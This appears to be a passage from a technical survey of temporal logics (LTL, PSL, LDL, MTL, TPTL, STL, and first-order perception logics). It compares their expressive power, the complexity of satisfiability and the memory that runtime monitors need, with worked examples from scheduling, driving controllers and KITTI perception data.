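The proof of the second claim uses the fact that every Boolean combination of closure formulas has an automaton that accepts by entering a final region and never leaving it. Suppose such an automaton has n states and accepts exactly the traces with infinitely many p's. It must accept the trace on which n+1 empty steps follow each p. Once in the final region, its run visits some state twice within a single stretch of empty steps. Repeating that loop forever gives an accepting run on a trace with only finitely many p's, which is a contradiction.

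In 2007, Lange then combined closure with LTL operators and left two questions open. The first is whether until adds anything to a language that already has F and closure. Until adds nothing when it is applied to simple propositions, because p U q is equivalent to F q ∧ Cl(p* ∘ q ∘ true*), but this equivalence does not extend easily to nested formulas. The question seems to have no published answer.

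LTL with closure cannot express every omega-regular language. Lange suspected that it cannot express "p holds at infinitely many even steps", and a short proof confirms this. PSL can express the property with the formula e ↦ ¬(e ↦ ¬p), where e = (true ∘ true)* ∘ true.

1. Take any formula built from LTL operators and closure formulas. A closure formula is a safety property, so at any point either nothing can violate it any more or some finite continuation does. Joining enough such continuations gives a finite word m that settles every closure formula in the given formula, wherever the evaluation of that closure formula began before m. Add a step if the length of m is even.
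2. Consider the traces that consist of k copies of m followed by {p}, ∅, {p}, ∅ and so on forever. In every copy except the last, the closure formulas have the same pattern of truth values, because the next copy settles them.
3. Replace the closure formulas with new propositions that have those truth values. What remains is an LTL formula on a trace that begins with k−1 identical blocks. For large enough k, its value does not change when one more block is added, because LTL cannot count blocks modulo two.
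4. Since m has odd length, one more copy moves the endless p's from even steps to odd steps or back. The property changes its truth value and the formula does not.

LTL with closure is therefore strictly between LTL and PSL in expressive power.

### What intersection costs

The expression r ∩ s matches a segment if r and s both match it. Eisner and Fisman motivate it with three printers that must each report success or an error before a job counts as done. Without intersection, the expression has to list every order in which the reports can arrive. A robot with ten sensors that must each calibrate exactly once before departure raises the same problem. Intersection adds no expressive power, because regular languages are closed under it, but it makes short expressions stand for large automata:

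1. An automaton for r ∩ s has to follow both patterns over the same steps, so each of its states is a pair of a state for r and a state for s. With 10 states for r and 20 for s, there are up to 200 pairs.
2. Every further intersection multiplies the number again. Separate automata that check whether the length of a segment is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 need 17 states in total, but a single automaton for all four conditions needs 210.
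3. For each sensor, the automaton must know whether it has calibrated yet. Ten sensors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, although the expression has only doubled in length.

Adding regular expressions can make it harder to decide satisfiability, that is, whether any trace satisfies a formula. Engineers need to check this because no controller can meet a contradictory specification. For LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete. By Lange's rule of thumb, it remains PSPACE-complete with ordinary regular expressions but becomes EXPSPACE-complete with expressions that include intersection. In the worst case, an algorithm then needs memory exponential in the length of the formula. The same bounds apply to model checking.

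The upper bound follows from the product construction, which turns a formula into an exponentially larger one in a logic whose satisfiability problem is in PSPACE. For the lower bound, Lange uses a trace with an n-bit counter that increases by one at each step and wraps around. An expression of length proportional to n matches exactly the segments of 2ⁿ+1 steps by requiring that every counter bit has the same value at both ends and that the counter reaches zero exactly once after the first step. A short formula can therefore compare each step with the one 2ⁿ steps later. This is enough to encode the tiling of an infinite corridor of width 2ⁿ, a problem known to be EXPSPACE-hard.

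Deciding whether an expression with intersection matches anything is in PSPACE, and so is satisfiability for the temporal operators with ordinary expressions. The extra exponential appears only when a logic combines the temporal operators with expressions that use intersection.

The PSPACE result also assumes that size means written length. Roy and colleagues use a measure that counts a repeated subexpression only once. Under that measure, if r₁ = true ∘ true, r₂ = r₁ ∘ r₁, r₃ = r₂ ∘ r₂ and so on, then rₙ has size n+1 but spans 2ⁿ steps, without any intersection. Lange notes that this doubling could replace the intersections in the hardness proof. Numerical repetition has the same effect, since true[\*1000] is short but stands for a thousand steps.

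Adding complement to regular expressions raises the complexity further. Even deciding whether an expression with complement matches anything is nonelementary. PSL has negation for formulas but not for regular expressions.

### What the monitor has to store

The table gives worst-case sizes in terms of the written length of the formula. A monitor can run a nondeterministic automaton by storing one bit per state to record whether some run could currently be in that state. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each combination of these bits, so it can be exponentially larger.

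| Language | Satisfiability | Nondeterministic automaton | Deterministic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | exponential | doubly exponential |
| LTL with triggers and ordinary expressions | PSPACE-complete | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same with intersection | EXPSPACE-complete | doubly exponential | triply exponential |

These are upper bounds, and a monitor need not build the automaton in advance. Claessen and Mårtensson give rules that rewrite a PSL formula after each step, much like the formula progression described earlier. They use a non-overlapping version of triggers, written ⇒, in which the formula starts at the step after the match. The match may be empty, so the self-check rule is (true[\*4])* ⇒ check. The first step must contain a self-check, and after it the remaining requirement is true[\*3] ∘ (true[\*4])* ⇒ check. The next two steps reduce true[\*3]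 to true[\*2] and then to true, and the fourth step restores the original formula. The monitor cycles through these four formulas and reports a violation if a required check is missing.

The rule for the intersection r ∩ s rewrites r and s separately. A monitor for a single segment whose length must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7 can therefore store four small expressions instead of a table with 210 states.

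This saving does not help when a formula starts a new count at every step. Suppose the trace carries a ten-bit counter, and a mode bit p has to repeat with period 1,024. If r is Lange's expression for segments of 1,025 steps, the rule is

G(p → (r ↦ p)) ∧ G(¬p → (r ↦ ¬p)).

Any monitor for this rule has to remember the last 1,024 values of p, because each one determines what the trace must contain later. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states, yet the monitor's memory is only 1,024 bits, so the number of states is a poor guide to whether a monitor is practical. But each additional counter bit doubles the memory, so a thirty-bit counter would require 128 megabytes for a single rule.

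Many everyday rules avoid these worst cases. Eisner and Fisman describe a subset of PSL for which an automaton whose size is linear in the formula's size can detect violations. Roughly, the subset allows temporal operators on at most one side of each binary temporal operator. The weak version of the delivery rule can be written in this subset. Monitoring the weak version catches every violation that monitoring the strong version would, because no finite prefix can prove that a delivery will never come.

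The automaton detects only informative violations, in which the prefix alone shows why the formula fails. The formula F G p ∧ F G ¬p is a contradiction, so every prefix is bad, meaning that no continuation can satisfy the formula, but no prefix is informative. For LTL safety formulas, detecting every bad prefix raises the worst-case size of the nondeterministic automaton from exponential to doubly exponential.

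### How much shorter PSL formulas can be

Roy and colleagues measure the gap between PSL and LTL with the traces T(i) from Wolper's theorem, on which p holds everywhere except at step i. Their formula is (p ∘ p)* ↦ X p, which has size 5 for every n. It behaves as follows for n ≥ 1:

- On T(2n), the pattern matches the prefixes of length 2, 4, …, 2n. The longest of these ends at step 2n−1, so X p requires p at step 2n, which is exactly where the gap is. The trace violates the formula.
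- On T(2n+1), the longest matching prefix also has length 2n, because the next even length would include the gap. X p requires p at step 2n, where it holds. The trace satisfies the formula.

The printed proposition has these roles reversed, with T(2n) as the positive example and T(2n+1) as the negative one. Exchanging the two makes it correct except when n = 0, because the formula holds on both T(0) and T(1). The lower bound for LTL is unaffected, because negating a formula that separates the traces in one direction gives a formula that separates them in the other.

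The smallest LTL formula for the corrected task is p preceded by 2n next-operators, which has size 2n+1. It is shorter than the PSL formula for n = 1, the same size for n = 2, and longer from n = 3 on. The PSL formula also separates all these pairs at once, whereas LTL needs a new formula for each n.

Regular expressions also shorten rules that LTL can already express. In an example by Eisner and Fisman, a request counts as acknowledged if "ack" comes four to six steps later and "busy" holds in between. From then on, "busy" has to hold until "done":

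G((req ∘ busy[\*3..5] ∘ ack) ↦ (busy U done)).

Their LTL version nests six next-operators and repeats "busy U done" three times. If the window were forty to sixty steps, it would nest sixty next-operators and repeat "busy U done" 21 times, while only the two numbers in the PSL formula would change. The shorter formula helps the reader more than it reduces the monitor's work, because the monitor still has to track the longer window.

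### Other languages with the same power

Several other logics define exactly the omega-regular languages, and their satisfiability problems are also PSPACE-complete. They differ mainly in how easy they are to read and write.

Later versions of Wolper's extension of LTL use finite automata as operators in place of grammars. The approach is general, but every new pattern means designing another automaton.

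The linear-time mu-calculus adds recursion to "next". In it, even(p) is νZ (p ∧ X X Z), where νZ stands for the largest set Z of traces such that p holds now and the trace two steps later is also in Z. The dual operator μ gives the smallest such set, which forces something to happen after finitely many rounds. The formula for even(p) is short, but nested recursion soon becomes hard to follow. For example, G F p is νZ μY ((p ∧ X Z) ∨ X Y). Lange translates PSL into this logic.

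Linear dynamic logic (LDL) is closest to PSL. In *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi argues that PSL and the other industrial languages are not clean enough for theoretical study, and proposes LDL as the standard logic. Its main operators are ⟨r⟩f, which means that some segment from here matches r and f holds at the step after it, and [r]f, which means that f holds at the step after every segment from here that matches r. A pattern may also contain a test f?, which checks a temporal formula without moving to the next step. "Until" is then a special case, since f U g can be written as ⟨(f? ; true)*⟩ g, where the semicolon stands for sequence.

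In LDL, a formula that follows a pattern is evaluated from the step after the pattern ends, and a pattern may match the empty segment. The formula [(true ; true)*] p therefore requires p at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, whereas the nearly identical PSL formula requires it at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Anyone who translates specifications between the two languages has to adjust every pattern.

De Giacomo and Vardi adapt LDL to finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Their logic, LDLf, defines exactly the regular languages, while LTLf defines only the star-free ones. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both. Each LDLf formula translates into an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once. The number of states in this automaton is linear in the size of the formula. An equivalent nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger,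 and a deterministic one doubly exponentially larger, as for LTLf.

LDLf can express the rule that the robot has pressed the lamp switch an even number of times by the end of the episode. Let e be the pattern ((¬press)* ; press ; (¬press)* ; press)* ; (¬press)*, which matches segments with an even number of presses. De Giacomo and Vardi translate a pattern e as ⟨e⟩ Last, where Last is true only at the final step. Under their definitions, e then covers only the steps before the final one, so the formula ignores a press at the final step. Splitting off the last step, as Lange does for PSL, corrects this:

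⟨e⟩(Last ∧ ¬press) ∨ ⟨e ; press ; (¬press)*⟩(Last ∧ press).

The left half covers episodes that end without a press, and the right half covers episodes where a final press makes an odd count even. The same fix works for every regular expression, so the result about expressive power still holds.

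## What do clocks and measurements add?

LTL and PSL treat a trace as a sequence of steps and ignore how long each step lasts. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, show what this leaves out with two recordings from a job scheduler. The scheduler releases a job (p₁), completes it (q₁), and then does the same with a second job (p₂, q₂). The number in front of each event is the time since the previous one:

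- on time: (0, {p₁}), (3.5, {q₁}), (4, {p₂}), (8.2, {q₂})
- late: (0, {p₁}), (12.5, {q₁}), (4, {p₂}), (8.2, {q₂})

In the second recording the first job finishes well past its deadline, but no LTL formula distinguishes the two recordings. The truth of an LTL formula depends only on which propositions hold at each position and on the order of the positions, and without their times, both recordings are the same sequence, {p₁}, {q₁}, {p₂}, {q₂}. The same argument applies to PSL.

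### Deadlines on the operators

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches a time interval to the "until" operator. Its traces are timed words, in which every position i also has a time stamp τᵢ.

The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds at position i under the same conditions as φ U ψ in LTL, except that the position j where ψ holds must also satisfy a ≤ τⱼ − τᵢ ≤ b.

F[a,b] and G[a,b] are abbreviations, as F and G are in LTL, and a round bracket excludes an endpoint. Many papers require j > i, which changes only edge cases. The formula G(p₁ → F[0,10] q₁) holds on the first recording and fails on the second, and any other whole-number deadline from 4 to 12 would also separate them. Plain LTL can separate them too if the labelling adds the truth value of F[0,10] q₁ to each step as a new proposition. Ho and colleagues use this method to learn timed formulas with an LTL learner.

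Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without intervals that contain only a single point, such as [5,5]. It can require a response after 4.9 to 5.1 seconds, but not after exactly 5 seconds.

### When an interval is only an abbreviation

Suppose the scheduler's log has one step for every 0.1 time units, including idle steps. The first job then finishes at step 35 in one recording and step 125 in the other. LTL can now distinguish the two recordings by expressing "within 10 time units" as q₁ ∨ X(q₁ ∨ X(q₁ ∨ …)) with 100 next-operators.

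On evenly sampled traces, a bounded operator always abbreviates nested next-operators in this way. It makes formulas shorter but adds no expressive power. Sampling ten times as often adds one digit to the bound but 900 next-operators to the LTL formula. First-order logic can express that one step comes exactly 100 steps after another, so it can define any property that compares elapsed time with constants, and by Kamp's theorem LTL can then define it too. Adding clocks therefore does not make even(p) expressible. Measurements compared with fixed thresholds add no expressive power either, because "the gap is above 2 metres" is another atomic proposition.

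The translation fails when events arrive at irregular times, because any number of them can occur before a deadline, and the scheduler's recordings prove that LTL cannot express the deadline in this case. It also fails in continuous time, where a trace is a signal that gives each proposition a value at every moment. Playing a signal at half speed preserves the order of everything in it, so all LTL formulas keep their values, but a response that took 8 seconds now takes 16. Similarly, Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007) state in *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time* that LTL can express "promptly" in discrete time once someone fixes a number of steps, but not in continuous time.

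Rounding times to the ticks of a digital clock makes time discrete again but loses precision. Alur, Feder and Henzinger note in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* that two events exactly 5 ticks apart may be separated by as little as 4.1 or as much as 5.9 time units.

### Storing the time in a variable

Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) has a freeze quantifier, written x.φ, which stores the current time in the variable x before φ is evaluated. A later constraint such as x ≤ 5 means that at most 5 time units have passed since then. (Logics for perception systems use the same device to refer back to earlier video frames.) Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey, in *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL*, give the example

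G(problem → x.F(alarm ∧ F(failsafe ∧ x ≤ 5))).

A specification might require that, within 5 time units of any problem, the system sounds an alarm and then enters a fail-safe mode. MTL can set a deadline for each of the two delays, but this requirement limits their sum.

TPTL is at least as expressive as MTL, because φ U[a,b] ψ is x.(φ U (a ≤ x ≤ b ∧ ψ)). Alur and Henzinger conjectured that it is strictly more expressive and proposed a formula of this kind as the witness. Bouyer and colleagues proved the conjecture 15 years later, but found that the proposed witness works only for timed words. In continuous time, MTL can express "a b and then a c, within 2 time units" by distinguishing three cases:

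- b comes in the first unit and c in the second: F[0,1] b ∧ F[1,2] c.
- Both come in the first unit, or c follows b by at most one unit: F[0,1](b ∧ F[0,1] c).
- Both come in the second unit: F[0,1](F[0,1] b ∧ F[1,1] c).

The third formula is evaluated at the moment exactly one unit before c. That moment always exists in a signal, but in a timed word formulas have values only at events, and there may be no event then. The proof for timed words relies on this. For any precision of the time bounds and any nesting depth, it constructs two timed words with no events between time 0 and a moment just before time 2. Only one has a b followed by a c by time 2, but no MTL formula of that precision and depth distinguishes them.

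For continuous time, the paper uses a different witness, x.F(a ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ G(x ≤ 1 → ¬b)), which means roughly that the last event before time 1 is an a. This proof depends on MTL having only future operators, because if "since" (S) is added, the formula F[1,1](¬b S a) distinguishes the signals the proof uses.

Pandya and Shah (2011), in *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics*, prove that TPTL is strictly more expressive than MTL on timed words, even when MTL has past operators. *Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) proves that in continuous time, MTL with past operators and fractional bounds matches first-order logic with rational time shifts, which includes TPTL. With only whole-number bounds, MTL still lacks one ability, which *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) identifies as counting events within a time unit.

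### Several events before one deadline

Amir Pnueli suspected early on that logics like MITL cannot express "X and then Y within the next time unit". Hirshfeld and Rabinovich prove this with a signal on which p holds only at times 0, 2/3, 4/3, 2 and so on. They show by induction that, from some time onwards, every MITL formula over p has the same value as p, ¬p, "true" or "false". This holds mainly because every window of one time unit contains moments with p and moments without it, so F(0,1) φ is true everywhere if φ is p, ¬p or "true", and false everywhere if φ is "false".

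No MITL formula defines the property "p occurs at least twice within the next time unit". Unlike any MITL formula, the property is false for the first third of a unit between two neighbouring p's and true for the second third. A similar signal shows that operators that count up to n−1 events cannot count n events.

The Pnueli modalities add this ability directly. Pn[0,b](φ₁, …, φₖ) holds if φ₁ to φₖ become true one after another, in that order, within the next b time units. Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *MightyPPL*, illustrate them with a driver who must collect an item and deliver it within 15 minutes of the order, which for the delivery robot would be

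G(order → Pn[0,15](pickup, deliver)).

Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, mention schedulers limited to k thread switches in any M time units. One way to write this is G(switch → ¬Pn[0,M](switch, …, switch)), with k arguments because the switch at the start of the window also counts.

The two-argument Pnueli modality is essentially the TPTL formula x.F(b ∧ F(c ∧ x ≤ 2)) from the previous section. TPTL can express all Pnueli modalities in this way, but its satisfiability problem is undecidable. Adding Pnueli modalities to MITL doesn't change the complexity of satisfiability. *MightyPPL* describes what is believed to be the first tool that checks satisfiability for MITL with past operators and Pnueli modalities. Engineers therefore don't need the freeze quantifier for a rule that sets one deadline for a whole sequence of events.

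### Why exact time points are dangerous

The table lists the complexity of satisfiability in continuous time.

| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| MITL with intervals that start at 0 or have no upper end | PSPACE-complete |
| MITL | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MITL with Pnueli modalities | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL with bounded intervals only | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL | undecidable |
| TPTL | undecidable |

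Ouaknine and Worrell (2008), in *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic*, explain how exact time points make MTL undecidable. A formula can force a signal to encode the computation of a Turing machine, with one configuration in each time unit. Because time is dense, one unit can hold a tape of any length. The formula p ↔ F[1,1] p copies an unchanged tape cell to the same place in the next unit, and an unbounded G repeats the copying forever. The full formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the halting problem.

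Exact copying and endless repetition are both necessary. MITL removes exact copying, since an interval such as [0.9, 1.1] lets cells drift and change places. Bounded MTL removes endless repetition, but then it cannot express that something always holds.

Banning single-point intervals does not make TPTL decidable, according to *Generalizing Non-Punctuality for Timed Temporal Logic with Freeze Quantifiers* (2021). Two constraints that each allow a range of times can together allow only one, as in x.F(q ∧ x ≤ 5 ∧ x ≥ 5). The paper instead allows only one variable and forbids intervals that touch within the scope of the same freeze quantifier. The resulting logic is decidable and can still express the Pnueli modalities.

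Finite timed words are a partial exception. *On the Decidability and Complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Words* shows that MTL with only future operators is decidable over them, although its complexity is not primitive recursive. The formula G(p ↔ F[1,1] q) guarantees a q one unit after every p. But a q may also appear when no event happened one unit earlier, and no future formula can rule this out, so the simulated machine's tape may contain extra symbols. Past operators can forbid these symbols, and Pandya and Shah list MTL with past operators as undecidable even over finite timed words. Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *On Metric Temporal Logic and faulty Turing machines* that, over infinite timed words, MTL is undecidable despite the extra symbols.

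Undecidability rules out a general check that a specification is free of contradictions, or that a model satisfies it. A monitor can still evaluate a formula on a finite recording by trying every position. Exact deadlines increase the memory that a live monitor needs. For G(p → F[0,5] q), the monitor has to store only the time of the oldest unanswered p, because a q that answers this one in time also answers all later ones. For G(p → F[5,5] q), the monitor has to store the time of every p from the last 5 time units, and in dense time there can be any number of them. Since real clocks have finite precision, a requirement for exactly 5 seconds is usually better written with a tolerance.

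### Signals and the satisfaction margin

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces atomic propositions with comparisons on real-valued signals, such as d > 2 for a distance d. In addition to true or false, an STL formula has a satisfaction margin, usually called "robustness" in the literature. A positive margin means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates the formula. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, credit the definition to Donzé and Maler (2010). At time t, the margin ρ follows these rules:

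- for f > c, it is f(t) − c;
- for ¬φ, it is −ρ(φ);
- for φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two margins, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger;
- for G[a,b] φ, it is the smallest margin of φ between t+a and t+b, and for F[a,b] φ the largest;
- for φ U[a,b] ψ, take for each time t′ between t+a and t+b the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's smallest margin from t to t′. The result is the largest of these values.

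Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a car with a trained driving controller. The controller must keep a gap d of more than 2 metres for the next 2 seconds and brake within 1 second, where "brake" means a deceleration b of more than 3 m/s²:

G[0,2](d > 2) ∧ F[0,1](b > 3).

| Time (s) | d (m) | d − 2 | b (m/s²) | b − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −3 |
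| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4 | **1** |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | **0.2** | 5 | 2 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |

The margin of the distance rule is the smallest entry in the third column, 0.2. For the braking rule, it is the largest entry in the last column up to time 1.0, which is 1. The margin of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.2, so the controller narrowly meets the requirement.

The margin also limits how much measurement error there can be before the verdict may change. If a learned distance estimator is off by at most 0.1 metres, and the braking signal by at most 0.1 m/s², the formula still holds at the sampled times. Between samples, a gap that changes by at most 3 metres per second can fall up to 0.75 metres below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so a margin of 0.2 does not guarantee the 2-metre gap throughout. Sampling every 0.1 seconds would reduce the possible dip to 0.15 metres,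 and the same margin would be enough.

Now suppose the controller reacts half a second later. The gaps become 5.5, 4.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.7 metres, and the decelerations 0, 0, 0, 4 and 5 m/s². The distance rule has margin −1.3, the braking rule −3, and the whole formula −3. This number has two weaknesses:

- It compares metres with metres per second squared. With the gap in feet, the distance rule would have margin −4.3 and would determine the result. The sign does not depend on the units, but the size does, so engineers should scale the signals before they compare margins or train on them.
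- It measures errors in value but not in time. A controller that first touches the brake just after the deadline gets the same −3 for the braking rule as one that never brakes.

During a run, a monitor can compute an interval that is certain to contain the final margin. After 1 second of the first run, the braking rule's margin is already final, at 1. The distance rule's margin can still end anywhere from −2 (if the cars touch) to 0.7. The interval for the whole formula is therefore [−2, 0.7], which corresponds to the verdict "?" because it contains both negative and positive values.

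### STL in the training of controllers

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such intervals to train controllers. They combine STL with reward machines, which are finite automata that hand out rewards depending on what has happened so far. In one experiment, a controller has to balance a pole on a cart while it moves the cart to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stays there. Each step earns 1 point at first, 2 points once the cart has reached A, and 10 points in B. Some trained controllers settle for the 2 points and never leave the left side. The paper describes this behaviour with the formula

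F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0),

where x is the position of the cart and time counts steps. In other words, at some point between steps 100 and 200 the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on the left. In a second set of training runs, an episode ends as soon as this formula is true. All ten of those runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas without the formula some stayed at about 800.

Only the formula changed in this comparison, so it isolates the formula's effect better than the paper's grid-world experiment, in which an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12 cells, the average reward over five runs was 0.98 with the combined method and 0.20 with standard training. The standard agent lacked both the formulas and the intermediate reward for finding the key, so the difference can't be attributed to STL alone. The average and spread for standard training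 also match what one success in five runs would produce.

Both environments advance in equal steps, so LTL could express the same requirements. The cart formula would need next-operators nested 500 deep in LTL, but in STL it is short enough to read and adjust. The formulas guide the training but do not prove that the finished controller meets a requirement. For a highway driving task, the paper therefore triggers rewards with formulas that span at most 10 steps and tests the controller separately with formulas that span 100, such as "within the first 85 steps, begin a stretch of 15 steps in the right lane".

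## How are rules about particular objects and data written?

The delivery rule requires a delivery after every pickup, but the parcel delivered need not be the one the robot picked up. A robot that carries several parcels needs a stronger rule that requires it to eventually deliver every parcel it picks up. LTL can state this rule for parcel 7 as G(pickup₇ → F deliver₇), and for a fixed stock of 50 parcels as a conjunction of 50 such formulas. It cannot state the rule when the number of parcels has no fixed bound.

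An LTL formula contains finitely many propositions, so it can mention only parcels 1 to n, for some n. In one run, the robot picks up parcel n+1 and delivers it. In another, it picks up parcel n+1 but delivers parcel n+2 instead. Only the first run obeys the rule, but every proposition in the formula is false throughout both runs, so the formula has the same value on both. The same argument applies to PSL and the timed logics, because their formulas also contain finitely many propositions.

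An extra proposition marking the deliveries that match an earlier pickup would only move the memory into the labelling, as with counting. The labelling would have to record which parcels the robot has picked up so far. With n parcels there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so if n is unbounded, no finite automaton has enough states to distinguish them.

### Variables that keep their value

First-order temporal logic puts facts with values into the trace. A step may contain pickup(7) and deliver(3), and a formula may use variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The rule becomes

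G ∀x (pickup(x) → F deliver(x)).

The temporal operators work as in LTL, and a variable keeps its value when the evaluation moves to another step. If x stands for parcel 7 at the pickup, it still stands for parcel 7 at the later step where F requires a delivery. The freeze quantifier stores the time of the current step in a variable, which keeps that value at other steps. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time bounds to the temporal operators.

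Satisfiability is undecidable, as it is even for first-order logic without time. As with MTL, a monitor can still evaluate many formulas on a recording, but the memory it needs now depends on the data. For G ∀x (deliver(x) → O pickup(x)), where O means "at some earlier step", it has to store every parcel number picked up so far. Replacing O with "within the last hour" lets it discard older ones. Nested quantifiers add work, since k variables over n objects have nᵏ combinations of values. Infinitely many numbers x satisfy a negation such as ¬pickup(x), so practical monitors accept only formulas whose intermediate results they can store.

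### A cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

Perception systems need such variables because the number of objects changes from one video frame to the next. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, describe the 2018 accident in Tempe involving an Uber vehicle. Several sensors detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not consistently assign the pedestrian one class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. The paper derives from this case the requirement that a new object get a class within 1 second and keep it until the object disappears.

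Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can express this requirement. Its quantifiers range over the objects in the current frame, and its functions look up an object's class, the classifier's confidence and the coordinates of its bounding box. The prefix ∀o@x considers every object o in the current frame and stores the time in x. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), the paper's own language, extends TQTL with operators for regions. Without two redundant conditions, the paper's formula is

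G ∀o@x. [ (C(o) = none → F(x ≤ 1 ∧ G ∃o′. (o′ = o ∧ C(o′) ≠ none))) ∧ (C(o) ≠ none → G ∀o′. (o′ = o → C(o′) = C(o))) ].

Here C(o) is the object's class in the frame where the quantifier binds it, and C(o′) is its class in the frame under evaluation. The first half covers objects without a class, and the second half forbids an object's class from changing once it has one.

The paper checks the formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes. The classes come from the detection network SqueezeDet, and the researchers assigned the object numbers by hand. These are the entries for object 2:

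| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edge of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479, 690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493, 699 |
| 2 | 0.08 | **pedestrian** | 0.65 | 511, 724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493, 705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551, 658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506, 695 |

The formula is false because the object labelled a cyclist in frame 1 is labelled a pedestrian in frame 2, although its box has hardly moved. The second switch, in frame 4, looks like a numbering error rather than a change of class. The box is suddenly half as wide and closely matches the one listed as object 3 in the frames before and after. The monitor cannot distinguish a numbering error from a change of class.

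The formula also differs from the English sentence in two ways:

- After an object gets its class, G ∃o′ requires it to be present in every remaining frame. An object that appears without a class, gets one in time and then drives out of view violates the formula. Deleting that G fixes this, because the second half already keeps the class stable.
- The second half still applies when an object number disappears and returns. Number 4 is a pedestrian in frame 0, is missing from frames 1 and 2, and is a car in frame 3. The formula counts this as a violation, whereas the English rule stops applying once the object disappears.

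Both differences come from quantifying over the objects in a frame. When the object is gone, a "there exists" rule is false, while a "for all" rule is true because there is nothing to check. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which result a missing object should give.

### Overlap and occlusion

According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, TQTL cannot express that an object's boxes must overlap from frame to frame. Object 3 would fail this requirement, because its box runs from pixel 522 to 632 in frame 0 and from 877 to 972 in frame 1, as if the same pedestrian had crossed the street in 0.04 seconds.

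STPL can, because it treats an object's box as a region σ(o), a set of points. Formulas can form intersections, unions and complements of regions, measure their area and test whether they are empty. Some operators also combine regions over time: Gˢ gives the points that a region covers in every frame of an interval, and Fˢ gives the points that it covers in at least one. The self-overlap rule is then

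G ∀o. nonempty(Gˢ[0,3] σ(o)),

where the interval counts frames. It requires at least one point that the object covers in the current frame and in each of the next three. By contrast, G nonempty(σ(o)) would only require the region to contain some point in each frame, possibly a different one every time. Gˢ in effect puts a "there exists a point" in front of the temporal operator.

The paper's main spatial example is a rule about occlusion. If the system has detected an object with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, another object's box must overlap the place where it was. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this rule to check KITTI's tracking labels, which mark some objects as "largely occluded". They found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor took less than 2 seconds to find three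 frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label seemed inconsistent with the labels of other occluded cars. A consistency rule can thus expose errors in training data without a correct set of labels for comparison.

Region operators can also make a formula less dependent on object numbers, by requiring an overlapping box in the next frame instead of the same number. The paper's version also requires the classes to match, which would make the class rule useless because an object that changed class would count as a new object. Overlap alone does not work for the six KITTI frames either, because in frame 0 SqueezeDet places a pedestrian box entirely inside the cyclist's box.

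### What nested variables cost

Checking an LTL formula on a finite recording takes time polynomial in the size of both. For STPL this problem is PSPACE-hard, because formulas can store several times and compare them later. This lets STPL encode quantified Boolean formulas, and deciding whether these are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the encoding, each Boolean variable gets two frames of its own, one for "true" and one for "false". A G followed by a freeze quantifier covers both frames, an F followed by a freeze quantifier needs only one of them to work, and in the innermost part of the formula the stored times determine each variable's value.

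The paper identifies a fragment that is faster to check, in which no time or object variable occurs inside the scope of another freeze quantifier. The class rule belongs to this fragment because it stores only one time. The fragment excludes a rule that an object leaving on the right may only reappear on the right within the next second, because its formula stores two frames and uses objects from both. Within the fragment, checking time grows with the square of the number of frames and with nᵏ, for n objects per frame and k nested object variables, so it is polynomial only if k is fixed. Regions also need a suitable data structure, such as a tree that divides the image into quarters, because spatial operations on plain lists of rectangles can take exponential time.

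The paper's run times, in seconds, come from a laptop and driving videos with 20 to 24 objects in the fullest frame:

| Rule | Nested object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects stay inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Some object moves to the right in the next frame | 2 | 0.132 | 11.31 |
| No object moves, with a stored time | 2 | 1.25 | 63.52 |
| No object moves, with Gˢ and Fˢ | 1 | 0.006 | 0.176 |
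| A vanished object overlapped another one | 3 | 2.23 | 46.88 |

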